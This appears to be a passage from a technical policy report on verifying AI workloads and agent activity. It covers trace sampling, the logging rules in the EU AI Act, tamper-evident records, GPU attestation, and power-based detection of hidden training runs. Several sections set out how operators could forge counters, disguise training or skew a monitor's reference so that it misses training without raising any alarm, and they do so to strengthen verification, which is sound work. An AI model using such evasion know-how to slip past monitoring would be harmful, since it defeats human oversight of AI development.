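Many operators keep only a sample of their traces. Agents increase the pressure to sample because they take many steps for each task. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes a coding agent's telemetry as a wall of text that is expensive to store and hard to understand.

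The best-known early example of sampling is Dapper, a tracing system that Google engineers described in a 2010 paper. Its first production version kept an average of one trace in 1,024. This worked well for finding faults in busy services because important faults usually happened often enough to appear in the sample.

At that rate, the chance of keeping the trace of any single event is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. If an event happens in 1,000 separate traces, each sampled independently, the chance of keeping at least one is about 62 per cent, using the formula for checking training segments. The chance reaches 95 per cent only at about 3,070 traces.

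Suppose a service handles a million tasks in a day and keeps about 980 traces. If none of those traces contains a certain kind of harmful action, the agents could still plausibly have taken it thousands of times.

A random sample of logs can support a claim about typical behaviour, such as the share of tasks that use a refund tool. It is close to useless for showing that something never happened or for investigating a single customer's complaint.

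What logs can show also depends on how a system chooses which traces to keep. Some systems decide at the start of a task. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available by then, including the operation and the requested model, but the agent's later actions are still unknown. Other systems decide after the task ends and keep, for example, every trace with an error. That rule would keep the trace of a failed refund, but would probably discard the trace of a successful refund to the wrong person, because it contains no error.

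A regulator could instead require operators to keep every trace that includes certain actions, such as payments or changes to medical records, and let them keep only a sample of the rest. Without message content, these traces should be small enough to store in full. But the operator's software would have to recognise such actions reliably, which is hard when an agent can run any command.

Some steps never produce a span to sample. In *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), OpenTelemetry explains that engineers spend substantial time adding instrumentation to each new AI framework, and that the code then needs maintenance as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

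### Anthropic's trace export

On 14 October 2026 Anthropic began offering customers OpenTelemetry traces of the agents they build on its platform. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), customers can receive a record of every agent turn, model call and tool use, with timings, token counts and identifiers. The traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI and work with any monitoring tool that accepts its transmission format. The service is in public beta.

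This makes traces like the one above much easier to get. It also gives a second organisation a copy of the record. If Anthropic and a customer later disagreed about which model the customer had used, the customer would have its own archive of what Anthropic reported at the time.

The customer would have to do most of the work of turning the traces into evidence. For agents that Anthropic hosts, and for direct calls to its models, the customer has to set up a destination before any traces arrive, then decide how long to keep them and who looks at them. Anthropic advises reviewing an agent's traces and widening its access "as it proves reliable", but leaves the customer to judge what reliable means.

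When a customer's own program runs a tool, Anthropic's servers handle only the model's request for the tool and the result that the program sends back. The tool runs on the customer's machines, so only the customer can record what it does.

The level of detail in logs varies among Anthropic's products. Claude Code's tracing is off by default. Customers who turn it on get spans that link each prompt to the model requests and tool runs that followed, but Fiddler reports that those spans omit the model's responses and the tools' inputs and outputs. For Claude's add-ins to Microsoft Office, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes a full audit trail, including prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Two companies that both have OpenTelemetry traces of their Claude agents could therefore hold very different records.

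### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, such as those companies use to hire people or decide who gets credit. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, and a general-purpose model doesn't count merely because it is powerful.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works after it goes on sale. For most systems the Act doesn't list particular fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There the logs must include at least:

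- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

OpenTelemetry's tool span lacks the kind of information in the last item. The Act requires a record of human involvement, but only for this narrow group of systems.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. With an agent, control may be split among the company that supplies the model, the company that wrote the agent and the employer that uses it, so a regulator might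 have to collect three sets of logs and match them up. Shared trace identifiers would make the matching much easier.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them through an amendment in the Digital Omnibus package. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as lifts. There is no record yet of how regulators enforce the logging rules.

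The delay also gives standards bodies more time. An international committee has been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging, which the European standards organisations plan to adopt. If the European Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, regulators will presume that companies that follow it meet the requirements it covers. The Act doesn't mention OpenTelemetry, but a company could use it to produce the logs, as long as it recorded what the law and the standard require and didn't discard those records through sampling.

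### Traccia and AI Trust OS

Several companies hope to sell software that turns telemetry into proof of compliance. *Traccia*, by Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) at Algen.AI, describes one such platform, which the company built on OpenTelemetry. The platform collects traces, checks them against policies and stores them with hashes so that later changes can be detected. It then assembles packages of evidence for particular articles of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 14 (on human oversight), 19 and 26(6).

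Naik and colleagues usefully distinguish observing a system from governing it, since logging a bad action doesn't prevent it. But their paper offers little evidence that their platform, Traccia, does either well. Its outline has no section for tests. The paper also gives "llm.prompt" and "llm.system" as examples of standard field names, but the names in OpenTelemetry's conventions begin with "gen_ai". The discrepancy is small, but it matters because Traccia maps fields to legal duties.

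A hash in such a package can show only that nobody has altered a trace since the software stored it. If the original trace had no record of human approval, it is not evidence of approval, even when filed under Article 14.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for finding "Shadow AI", meaning AI systems that a company doesn't know it has. For example, an engineer might connect a product to a new model without telling the compliance team. In the design, an AI agent scans the company's existing telemetry in two commercial monitoring tools, LangSmith and Datadog, and registers any AI system missing from the official list. Other programs use temporary, read-only access to check settings, without reading source code or prompts.

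Comparing a declared list of systems with observed activity is a good idea, and regulators could do it too. A single undeclared system in the telemetry would show that the declaration was incomplete. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it was complete, because the scan only finds systems that already send records to those tools, and an engineer who skipped the compliance review may also have skipped the instrumentation.

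Bandara and colleagues include employees of Deloitte and Accenture, which advise the kind of business that might buy such a system. They call their work a conceptual framework and evaluate it by measures such as coverage and discovery accuracy. This falls short of an independent trial in which outsiders hide a known number of AI systems in a company and count how many the software finds. In the last step of the design, a language model turns the results of passed checks into a report for the company's board, but a board or an auditor would presumably want to read about the failed checks first.

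### Whether anyone reads the logs

A company can keep complete logs and still miss what is in them, because a large service records more than people can read. If agents complete a million tasks a day and each reviewer can read 200 traces a day, ten reviewers will cover 0.2 per cent of the tasks. Companies can use software, often another AI model, to pick out suspicious traces, but it can raise false alarms, as GPU monitoring does. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of harmless tasks would produce about 10,000 alerts a day, enough to occupy 50 reviewers.

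A claim that a company "monitors its models" needs evidence of its own. An auditor could plant harmless test incidents among the normal traces, without telling the reviewers, and measure how many the reviewers find and how long it takes. The logs could also record who opened an alert and when, so that a verifier could calculate the usual delay. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act cover making and keeping logs. Other articles require companies to monitor high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't set how often someone must read the logs.

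## Protecting records against forgery and deletion

Suppose a GPU's power sensor measures 690 watts. Firmware on the chip turns the measurement into a number, and the driver on the host computer passes that number to the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). A monitoring program reads it from NVML and sends it to a database, perhaps through an OpenTelemetry collector. Months later, a verifier asks to see the record. The operator controls most of the software that handled the number and may have a reason to report 90 watts instead.

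| Stage | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, firmware and driver | The reading is false from the start | Hardware and firmware that the operator can't alter |
| On the way to the verifier | Someone replaces the reading | Digital signatures |
| On the way to the verifier | Someone sends a genuine reading from an earlier day | Fresh random challenges |
| Database | Someone deletes the reading | Sequence numbers |
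| Database | Someone edits the reading later | Hashes lodged with an outside party |

Signatures, challenges, sequence numbers and hashes are ordinary cryptography and need very little computation, but making sure that the reading is true in the first place is much harder.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Take three consecutive readings from the GPU:

- record 1: 14:00:00, 690 watts
- record 2: 14:00:01, 694 watts
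- record 3: 14:00:02, 688 watts

In a hash chain, the software hashes each record together with the previous hash. If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of data, the chain is:

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ + record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ + record 3)

The last hash depends on all three records. If the operator later changes 694 watts to 94, h₂ changes, and so does h₃. Anyone who kept the original h₃ can recompute the hash from the altered records and see that the two don't match.

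But if the only copy of h₃ is in the operator's database, the operator can recalculate the chain and replace h₃ too. So the operator has to give a copy of h₃ to someone else, such as the verifier or a timestamping service. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the operator can no longer change the records without being found out.

The operator can still change any record until it lodges the hash. Lodging a hash once a day at midnight leaves ten hours to alter a 2 p.m. reading, while lodging one every minute leaves at most a minute. Even the per-minute schedule takes little data, since one 32-byte hash can cover a whole cluster and a day's hashes total about 46 kilobytes.

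A chain is inconvenient when the verifier wants to check only a few records. To check record 2 against h₃, it needs every later record too. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records separately and then combining the hashes in pairs:

a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3)

d = H(a + b)

root = H(d + c)

The operator lodges only the root. To prove that record 2 is part of the tree, it supplies record 2 and the hashes a and c. The verifier calculates b, then d, then the root, and compares the result with the lodged root. It doesn't see the other two records. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that each produce one record a second, the tree for one minute would have 600,000 records. The proof for any one of them would need at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

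A hash is a poor way to hide a record that has few possible values, such as a power reading in whole watts, because someone could hash every value and look for a match. Designers usually deal with this by adding random data to each record before hashing it.

When the collector renames a field, it changes the record's bytes and therefore its hash. The operator can either commit to the records after the collector has processed them, or commit to the originals and keep those. Committing to the originals is better for a verifier because the commitment then also covers any records that the collector drops.

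Neither structure can detect readings that were false when they were recorded. If the driver had falsely reported 90 watts in each of those three seconds, the operator would have committed to three records of 90 watts, and every later check would have passed. A hash chain proves only that a record hasn't changed since the operator committed to it.

### Signatures, challenges and sequence numbers

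A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that a message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it. If a chip signed a power reading of 690 watts with a key that never left the chip, nobody between the chip and the verifier could change the number without invalidating the signature.

The value of a signature depends heavily on who holds the key. If the operator holds it, the signature shows only that the operator vouches for the number. That is still useful, because an operator caught with a false record couldn't blame somebody else for it.

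A signature doesn't expire by itself, so an operator could resend genuine records from a day of low activity. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, which the chip has to include in the signed message. Messages signed earlier won't contain that number, so the verifier can reject them.

Sequence numbers reveal deletions. If the chip numbers three records 1041, 1042 and 1043 and the verifier receives only the first and last, it knows one is missing. Deleting the most recent records leaves no gap, so the verifier also needs to know how many to expect. At one reading a second, that is 86,400 a day. The counter must also resume where it left off after a restart, and the operator must not be able to reset it.

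A missing record could result from either a network fault or a deletion. An agreement would need to specify how many gaps are acceptable, and even a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would allow each chip 86 unexplained seconds a day. Sequence numbers also cannot reveal chips at an undeclared site, because those chips send the verifier no records.

### A draft design for telemetry ledgers

*Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) combines several of these methods in a format for committing to telemetry now and checking it much later. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts the document as an Internet-Draft, a working paper that lasts at most six months. Revision 11, dated 6 September 2026, is an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement, and the IETF page lists no formal standing for it.

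El Khatabi's example is a factory gateway that collects sensor readings, but the same procedure could work for GPUs:

1. The software gathers records into a segment, which closes after a set time or when it reaches a size limit.
2. It hashes each record, sorts the hashes and combines them into a Merkle tree.
3. It writes a short summary of the segment, with the root of the tree, a serial number and the hash of the previous segment's summary. The segments therefore form a hash chain.
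4. It sends a hash of the summary to an outside timestamp authority, which signs it along with the time.

Months later, an auditor can check the summary against the timestamp, and any disclosed records against the summary. The operator can disclose every record, only some batches, or none. For 100,000 records in batches of 1,024, the summary contains 98 batch hashes, which take up only about 3.3 kilobytes.

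Each batch is a slice of the sorted list of hashes, so its records come from all over the segment instead of from one period. Suppose a segment holds one GPU's readings for a day, in 85 batches. An hour's 3,600 readings would be scattered across all 85, so the operator would have to disclose the whole day's readings to prove what happened between two and three o'clock. Hourly segments would solve this. The scattering does help with spot checks, because any single batch is close to a random sample of the day.

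Operators can choose to skip periods without records, in which case the next segment takes the next serial number. If someone switched the monitoring off for an hour, the serial numbers would have no gap, and only the outside timestamps would suggest a pause. A verifier should insist on the alternative setting, which produces a numbered segment for every period, even if it is empty.

According to El Khatabi, a successful check shows that the disclosed records match the commitment and that the commitment existed no later than the time on the timestamp. It doesn't show that the readings were true, that the disclosed segments are the only ones, or that a repeated record is a second reading rather than a replay. The basic design also doesn't require the operator to sign anything. El Khatabi warns that a false record can pass the check and then remain independently checkable for years.

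*Early Review of draft-elkhatabi-verifiable-telemetry-ledgers-05* (Clarke, May 2026), written for the IETF's operations group, gave an earlier version of the draft the result "Has issues". El Khatabi has published six versions since then. The design's main components are well established, and a regulator could require something similar before the IETF makes the design a standard, or even if it never does.

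### Three requirements for the hardware

The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built is useful only if its readings are genuine. They name three protections that a working system would need besides the classifier itself:

- **A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters.** The monitoring program has to get its values from a source that the operator can't interfere with, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
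- **An authenticated channel.** A key rooted in the hardware has to sign the readings on their way to the verifier, with nonces to prevent replay.
- **Secure boot of the monitoring software.** The hardware has to confirm that the monitoring program, including the classifier, is the approved one. Otherwise the operator could substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

Current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have parts of all three, but NVIDIA built them for a different purpose, confidential computing. This is a set of hardware features that protect a customer's code and data while a computer is using them, even from the computer's owner. The customer's work runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated and encrypted section of the host. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA's H100 and its successors extend this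 protection to the GPU. The host also needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor.

NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks its firmware for NVIDIA's signature and won't run firmware without it. The firmware then can't change until the next reset. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt all data they exchange, and each message has a tag that reveals tampering. They also count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old one that someone sends again.

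Attestation lets an outsider check this configuration. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the procedure. The verifier sends a nonce, and the driver passes the request to a management processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the software. The verifier checks the chip's certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the resulting fields, including the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the nonce matches.

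Passing attestation is strong evidence that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with authentic firmware, which is how NVIDIA describes the purpose of attestation. It doesn't measure how heavily the GPU was used in the past. The verifier also has to repeat attestation after every reset, because the firmware could have changed.

| Requirement | What current NVIDIA GPUs offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
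| Tamper-resistant reading of counters | Firmware that only NVIDIA can sign | Protection for the readings after they leave the firmware |
| Authenticated channel | A key in the chip, signed attestation reports, and an encrypted link to the virtual machine | The chip's signature on each power or memory reading |
| Secure boot of the monitor | Secure boot for the GPU's own firmware, and isolated virtual machines on the host | An approved monitor that the operator can't remove or replace |

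The counters are the weakest point. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Secure boot of the monitor is probably the closest to practical, because a confidential virtual machine could run an approved monitoring program and attest that it is doing so.

In confidential mode, the whole GPU belongs to a single virtual machine, normally the one that runs the developer's own programs. A monitor inside that virtual machine would run alongside the software it is supposed to watch, so the developer would have to accept a standard virtual machine with the monitor built in and give up the ability to change the monitor.

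A monitor outside the virtual machine would have less to read, because confidential mode limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. The mode also switches off the detailed performance counters, which a spy could use to infer what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this restriction for the counters in profiling tools, not for the power and temperature readings that Rahman and Tajdari use. A separate developer mode leaves the performance counters on, and the attestation report shows when it is active.

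Records should be easier to protect when a cloud company monitors its tenants, because the company can ordinarily take readings that the tenant can't alter. But if a tenant turns on confidential computing for good privacy reasons, the company may lose some of those readings. A rule that relied on cloud companies to detect training would need to specify which readings stay available to them in that mode.

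### What the vendor excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design is meant to resist threats including software attacks, replayed data, attempts to restore older software versions, and basic physical attacks such as attaching a recording device to the cables between chips. They list only two exclusions, sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

These exclusions are reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company. The cloud company has little to gain from taking its own chips apart, and if it cuts off the service, the bank will notice and complain. The exclusions are harder to accept when the operator is the party under suspicion. A government that wanted to hide a training run would be the kind of adversary that NVIDIA's design excludes, because it would have the chips in its own building for years, along with skilled engineers and plenty of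 money.

Denial of service is also a more serious problem for monitoring than for protecting a customer's secrets. In one example from the white paper, a host disconnects the virtual machine's network or the GPU's power. The secrets stay safe, but a monitor can no longer send readings. Hardware can't stop an operator from unplugging a cable, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when readings stop. For example, it could require the operator to let inspectors in within a day.

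According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, which isolate programs on a processor, and have shown practical, low-cost breaks of NVIDIA's confidential computing. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with updates, but a verifier would need to know that every chip had received them. Attestation helps by reporting the firmware version.

Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the system works from scattered and incomplete public information. Only the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel was open source. The researchers offered reasoned guesses about some components they couldn't test. They also found security problems, which they reported to NVIDIA. A US regulator might accept NVIDIA's word for what outsiders can't check, but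 a rival government probably wouldn't.

NVIDIA is nevertheless about to collect much more telemetry. It had described its data-centre monitoring software as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The aim is to find smuggled or diverted chips.

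Attestation suits that aim well, because the main question is whether a particular genuine chip is still where it should be. It is weaker evidence of what the chip is doing, because the readings come from NVIDIA's agent program on the operator's machine. But once a reading has reached NVIDIA's cloud, the operator can't secretly edit NVIDIA's copy. The service therefore gives some of the benefit of storing hashes with an outside party, although NVIDIA sees the full readings, not just hashes.

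### Timed computing tasks

In February 2026 Monfared and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need trustworthy counters. The verifier sends the GPU a computing task and measures how long the answer takes. If the GPU is busy with something else, the two jobs compete for the same parts of the chip, which delays the answer. The method is meant to give useful signals even if the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU.

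The researchers tested four kinds of task on an older T4 GPU or an H100, often with a language model running on the same chip.

| Task | What the GPU does | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries random inputs until a hash falls below a target | T4 | A small language model caused a moderate delay and a larger one a longer delay |
| Sequential delay | Squares large numbers repeatedly, each time starting from the last result | T4 | Steadier times than the hash puzzle, and clear delays when other work used the general-purpose arithmetic units |
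| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies matrices of 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Longer delays with larger language models |
| Memory residency | Computes hashes that depend on 60 gigabytes of random data stored in the GPU's memory | H100 | Over 350 milliseconds slower when the data was in the host's memory instead |

Each task puts pressure on a different part of the chip, and matrix multiplication occupies the matrix units that AI models rely on most.

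The verifier can also check the answers much faster than the GPU can produce them. Multiplying two of these matrices, A and B, takes 2 × 32,768³ operations, or about 7 × 10^13. To check the claimed product C, the verifier can choose a random vector r and test whether C × r equals A × (B × r), which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. In exact arithmetic, each test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five tests miss it at most once in 32. The five tests together take about 3 × 10^10 operations, over 2,000 times fewer than the multiplication.

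The time needed to solve a hash puzzle depends heavily on luck, and its standard deviation is as large as its mean. If an idle GPU needed 10 seconds on average, a single answer after 20 seconds would be unremarkable. Averaging 100 puzzles would reduce the standard error to about 1 second, small enough to make a slowdown from 10 to 12 seconds reasonably clear, but solving them would take about 17 minutes. The sequential task avoids most of this variation because it always has the same number of steps.

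In the memory test, the verifier first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. It then sends challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, or about one a minute on average. The GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still in its own memory. When the researchers also ran a language model with 72 billion weights, there wasn't room for both, so some of the random data moved to the host and the answers slowed visibly. The gap between fast and slow answers was still clear when they ran the test over a network.

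The tasks also differ in overhead, which Monfared and colleagues compared over ten minutes while a language model was running. The hash, sequential and matrix tasks ran continuously, which raised power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the model. The memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed, but it uses 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. Few companies would give up that much on chips that serve customers, so the test seems better suited to chips the operator has declared idle.

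The researchers call their results indicators and don't claim cryptographic proof of what a GPU did. They show that timings differ between busy and free GPUs, but they haven't set thresholds for telling them apart on a given kind of hardware. There are therefore no figures yet for how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a busy GPU. An overheated chip or a slow network could also delay an answer.

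It also isn't always clear which chip produced the answer. GPU models round numbers in slightly different ways, and the researchers propose using these differences as a fingerprint. The fingerprint can show that the answer came from an H100, but not which H100 produced it.

Above all, a delay doesn't show what the GPU was busy with. The competing work in these experiments was language model inference, so the results don't show whether the timings could distinguish inference from training. The tests are therefore better suited to checking a claim that a chip was idle than a claim that it ran only inference. An on-time answer shows that the GPU had capacity for the task at that moment, and a run of late answers would be a good reason to inspect the machine.

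## Checking declared work with power sensors the operator does not control

An operator that controls the software on its machines can report 90 watts for a GPU that draws 690. It can't falsify the reading from a meter that the verifier owns and has attached to the GPU's power supply. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, that reading reaches the verifier without passing through any chip or program that the operator controls. The operator can change it only by changing the work the GPU does.

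Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give further reasons to keep the monitoring device separate from the AI chip. A chip that does both jobs has to be fast as well as secure, and correcting a flaw in its hardware could mean replacing millions of chips. A separate sensor can be simple, and engineers can add it to existing data centres. But it gives only indirect evidence about the computation, so Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work.

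Some of the operator's records are easy to check against a power meter. If a job log lists a GPU as idle between two and three o'clock, and the meter shows 690 watts throughout, the log is wrong. But if the operator logged that hour as inference, the power level is weak evidence either way, because training and heavy inference can both bring a chip close to its power limit. The verifier then has to look at how the power changes from moment to moment.

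The verifier also has to make sure that no electricity bypasses its meter. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the meter's readings with the heat the building gives off.

### Where to measure

A current probe goes around the cables that supply a single GPU. The studies below use a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the changing magnetic field around a cable, so it can be installed without cutting the cable. The coil responds only to changes in current, and the one in these studies doesn't detect changes slower than about 34 cycles a second. It therefore couldn't distinguish a steady 690 watts from a steady 90. Telling them apart would take an ordinary power meter. The probe also misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board.

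A facility meter measures the supply to a whole building. It can't show what any one chip is doing, but it readily detects changes that thousands of chips make at the same moment. If 10,000 chips each raise and lower their power by 100 watts in unison, the total swings by a megawatt. If they do so independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total typically varies by about √10,000 × 100 watts, or 10 kilowatts.

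The chips in a large training run usually work in unison because they have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step. They draw more power while they calculate and less while they communicate. This cycle is hard to see on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the cycle changed the power draw of one A100, which was about 370 watts, by only a few watts.

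| | Current probe | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Around one GPU's power cables | On the supply to a building |
| Readings per second in the studies | About 200,000 to 10 million | Mostly 20 |
| Main sign of training | Changes within a single step | A cycle that repeats about once a second |
| Sensors for 10,000 GPUs | Up to 10,000 | One or a few |
| Tests so far | One GPU at a time | Simulated power |

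Metering individual racks would be a compromise between the two. Baker and colleagues note that it would require far fewer devices than putting a sensor on every chip, but the errors would be larger.

### Recognising training in one GPU's current

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp published 930 five-second recordings from a probe on one NVIDIA H200, taken at about 10 million readings a second. For each of 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

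Their detector uses two random forests, like Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage version. The 30 features describe the signal's shape, mostly how much of its power lies in each frequency range, and ignore its overall size. When tested on models it hadn't seen, the detector correctly labelled 97 per cent of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

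The optimiser update is the clearest sign of training in a power trace. The forward and backward passes consist largely of matrix multiplication, which reuses each number many times once the chip has fetched it from memory. The update fetches every weight and its gradient, does a handful of operations on them and writes the result back. An H200's matrix units could do more than 100 operations in the time the chip takes to fetch one byte, but the update needs only about one operation per byte. Most of the chip's arithmetic units therefore wait for memory, and the power dips briefly. Inference has no update, so it doesn't produce this dip.

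Almost all the useful information in the recordings was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95 per cent. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment than they did.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Each test used one kind of disguise, after the detector had been trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the four disguises. For the hardest, the estimated detection rate was between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that checks directly for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent, but caused some extra false alarms on recordings that the researchers hadn't used to set the rule. Rahman and Tajdari's on-chip detector caught a similar disguise 43 per cent of the time, but the two experiments differ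 too much to compare directly.

Disguises also slowed the training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report costs, the loss of training speed ranged from 28 to 69 per cent. A run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98 days:

30 ÷ (1 − 0.281) ≈ 42

30 ÷ (1 − 0.693) ≈ 98

An operator might accept the lower figure if nobody was in a hurry, but the higher one could make cheating pointless in a race between countries.

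The inference in this experiment was unusually uniform because it consisted only of prefill (reading prompts). A commercial service also does decode (writing answers), and the mix of the two changes throughout the day. Decode might have been easier than prefill to distinguish from training, but the recordings can't show this.

Some evidence already suggests that the detector doesn't transfer well. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two versions of it from the published data and applied them to new recordings from an H200. The version built only from recordings of ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of prefill, but it missed one run of hidden training completely. The version that also used recordings of disguised training caught that run, but it flagged all the honest prefill as training. The rebuilding may explain some of these errors,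 since Kimpson's copy reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. But a verifier given either version could not have known in advance which mistake it would make.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A detector like Gargiulo and Kulp's has to recognise every kind of training, including training disguised in ways nobody has thought of yet. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record signals such as power and network traffic. Later, the inspectors would check only whether new signals matched the recorded ones. An operator who wanted to hide training would then have to make it look like one particular permitted job, which should be harder than making it look unlike training.

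The inspectors wouldn't need to see everything the chips process. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signals whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. The operator could therefore use harmless questions for the recording and keep sensitive ones private.

Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of this idea with an external sensor in November 2026. The test used 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The software compares each five-second window with recordings of that work in four steps:

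1. An isolation forest learns from recordings of declared work alone. It splits the data again and again at random points, and windows that it can separate from the rest in only a few splits get a high score for being unusual.
2. A second set of declared recordings fixes the threshold, at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceed.
3. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, and the software flags it if its score is above the threshold.
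4. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows have flags, and ends after five windows in a row without one.

On the main test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. Across separate recordings with five kinds of disguise, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. None of the disguises had been designed to defeat this detector, and they didn't include the kind that had caused the most trouble in earlier studies.

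The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only about 28 minutes generating answers. There were no false alarms in that time, but with so little data the true rate during generation could still be as high as about six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 an hour.

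Kimpson fitted a conventional classifier to labelled examples of training and declared work from the same GPU, and it did nearly as well. It also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. The main advantage of comparing with declared work is that the verifier can build the monitor without examples of hidden training.

The drawback is that an alarm shows only that work was undeclared. When the GPU ran non-AI programs that weren't in the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier did not flag them. The monitor also flagged a program that ran the steps of training but discarded every update, so that no model changed. An agreement could deal with this by requiring operators to declare all their work, so that any departure from the declaration would be worth asking about. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly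 in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

Commercial operators might trigger such investigations often because they serve many models and change their software frequently. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again whenever a new type of work has a new signature. Nobody has measured how much recording this would take for a large company.

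### The reference recording as a calibration

The two sets of declared recordings form the monitor's reference. Recording them calibrates the monitor, but the operator controls the GPU during this process, so the operator could skew the reference used to check its own work.

Kimpson deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways. In some cases the monitor raised alarms on honest work, and the verifier could see that something was wrong, but in others it missed hidden training while appearing to work perfectly.

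| Reference | Hidden training | Honest declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Forest learned decode only, but the threshold recordings also included idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training mixed into about 5% of the threshold recordings | One kind of hidden training missed completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |

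An honest inspector could cause the result in the third row by leaving one kind of declared work out of one of the two sets. Here, the forest was fitted on data with no idle GPUs, so it gave idling very high scores, and those scores raised the threshold. Hidden training then fell below the threshold along with everything else.

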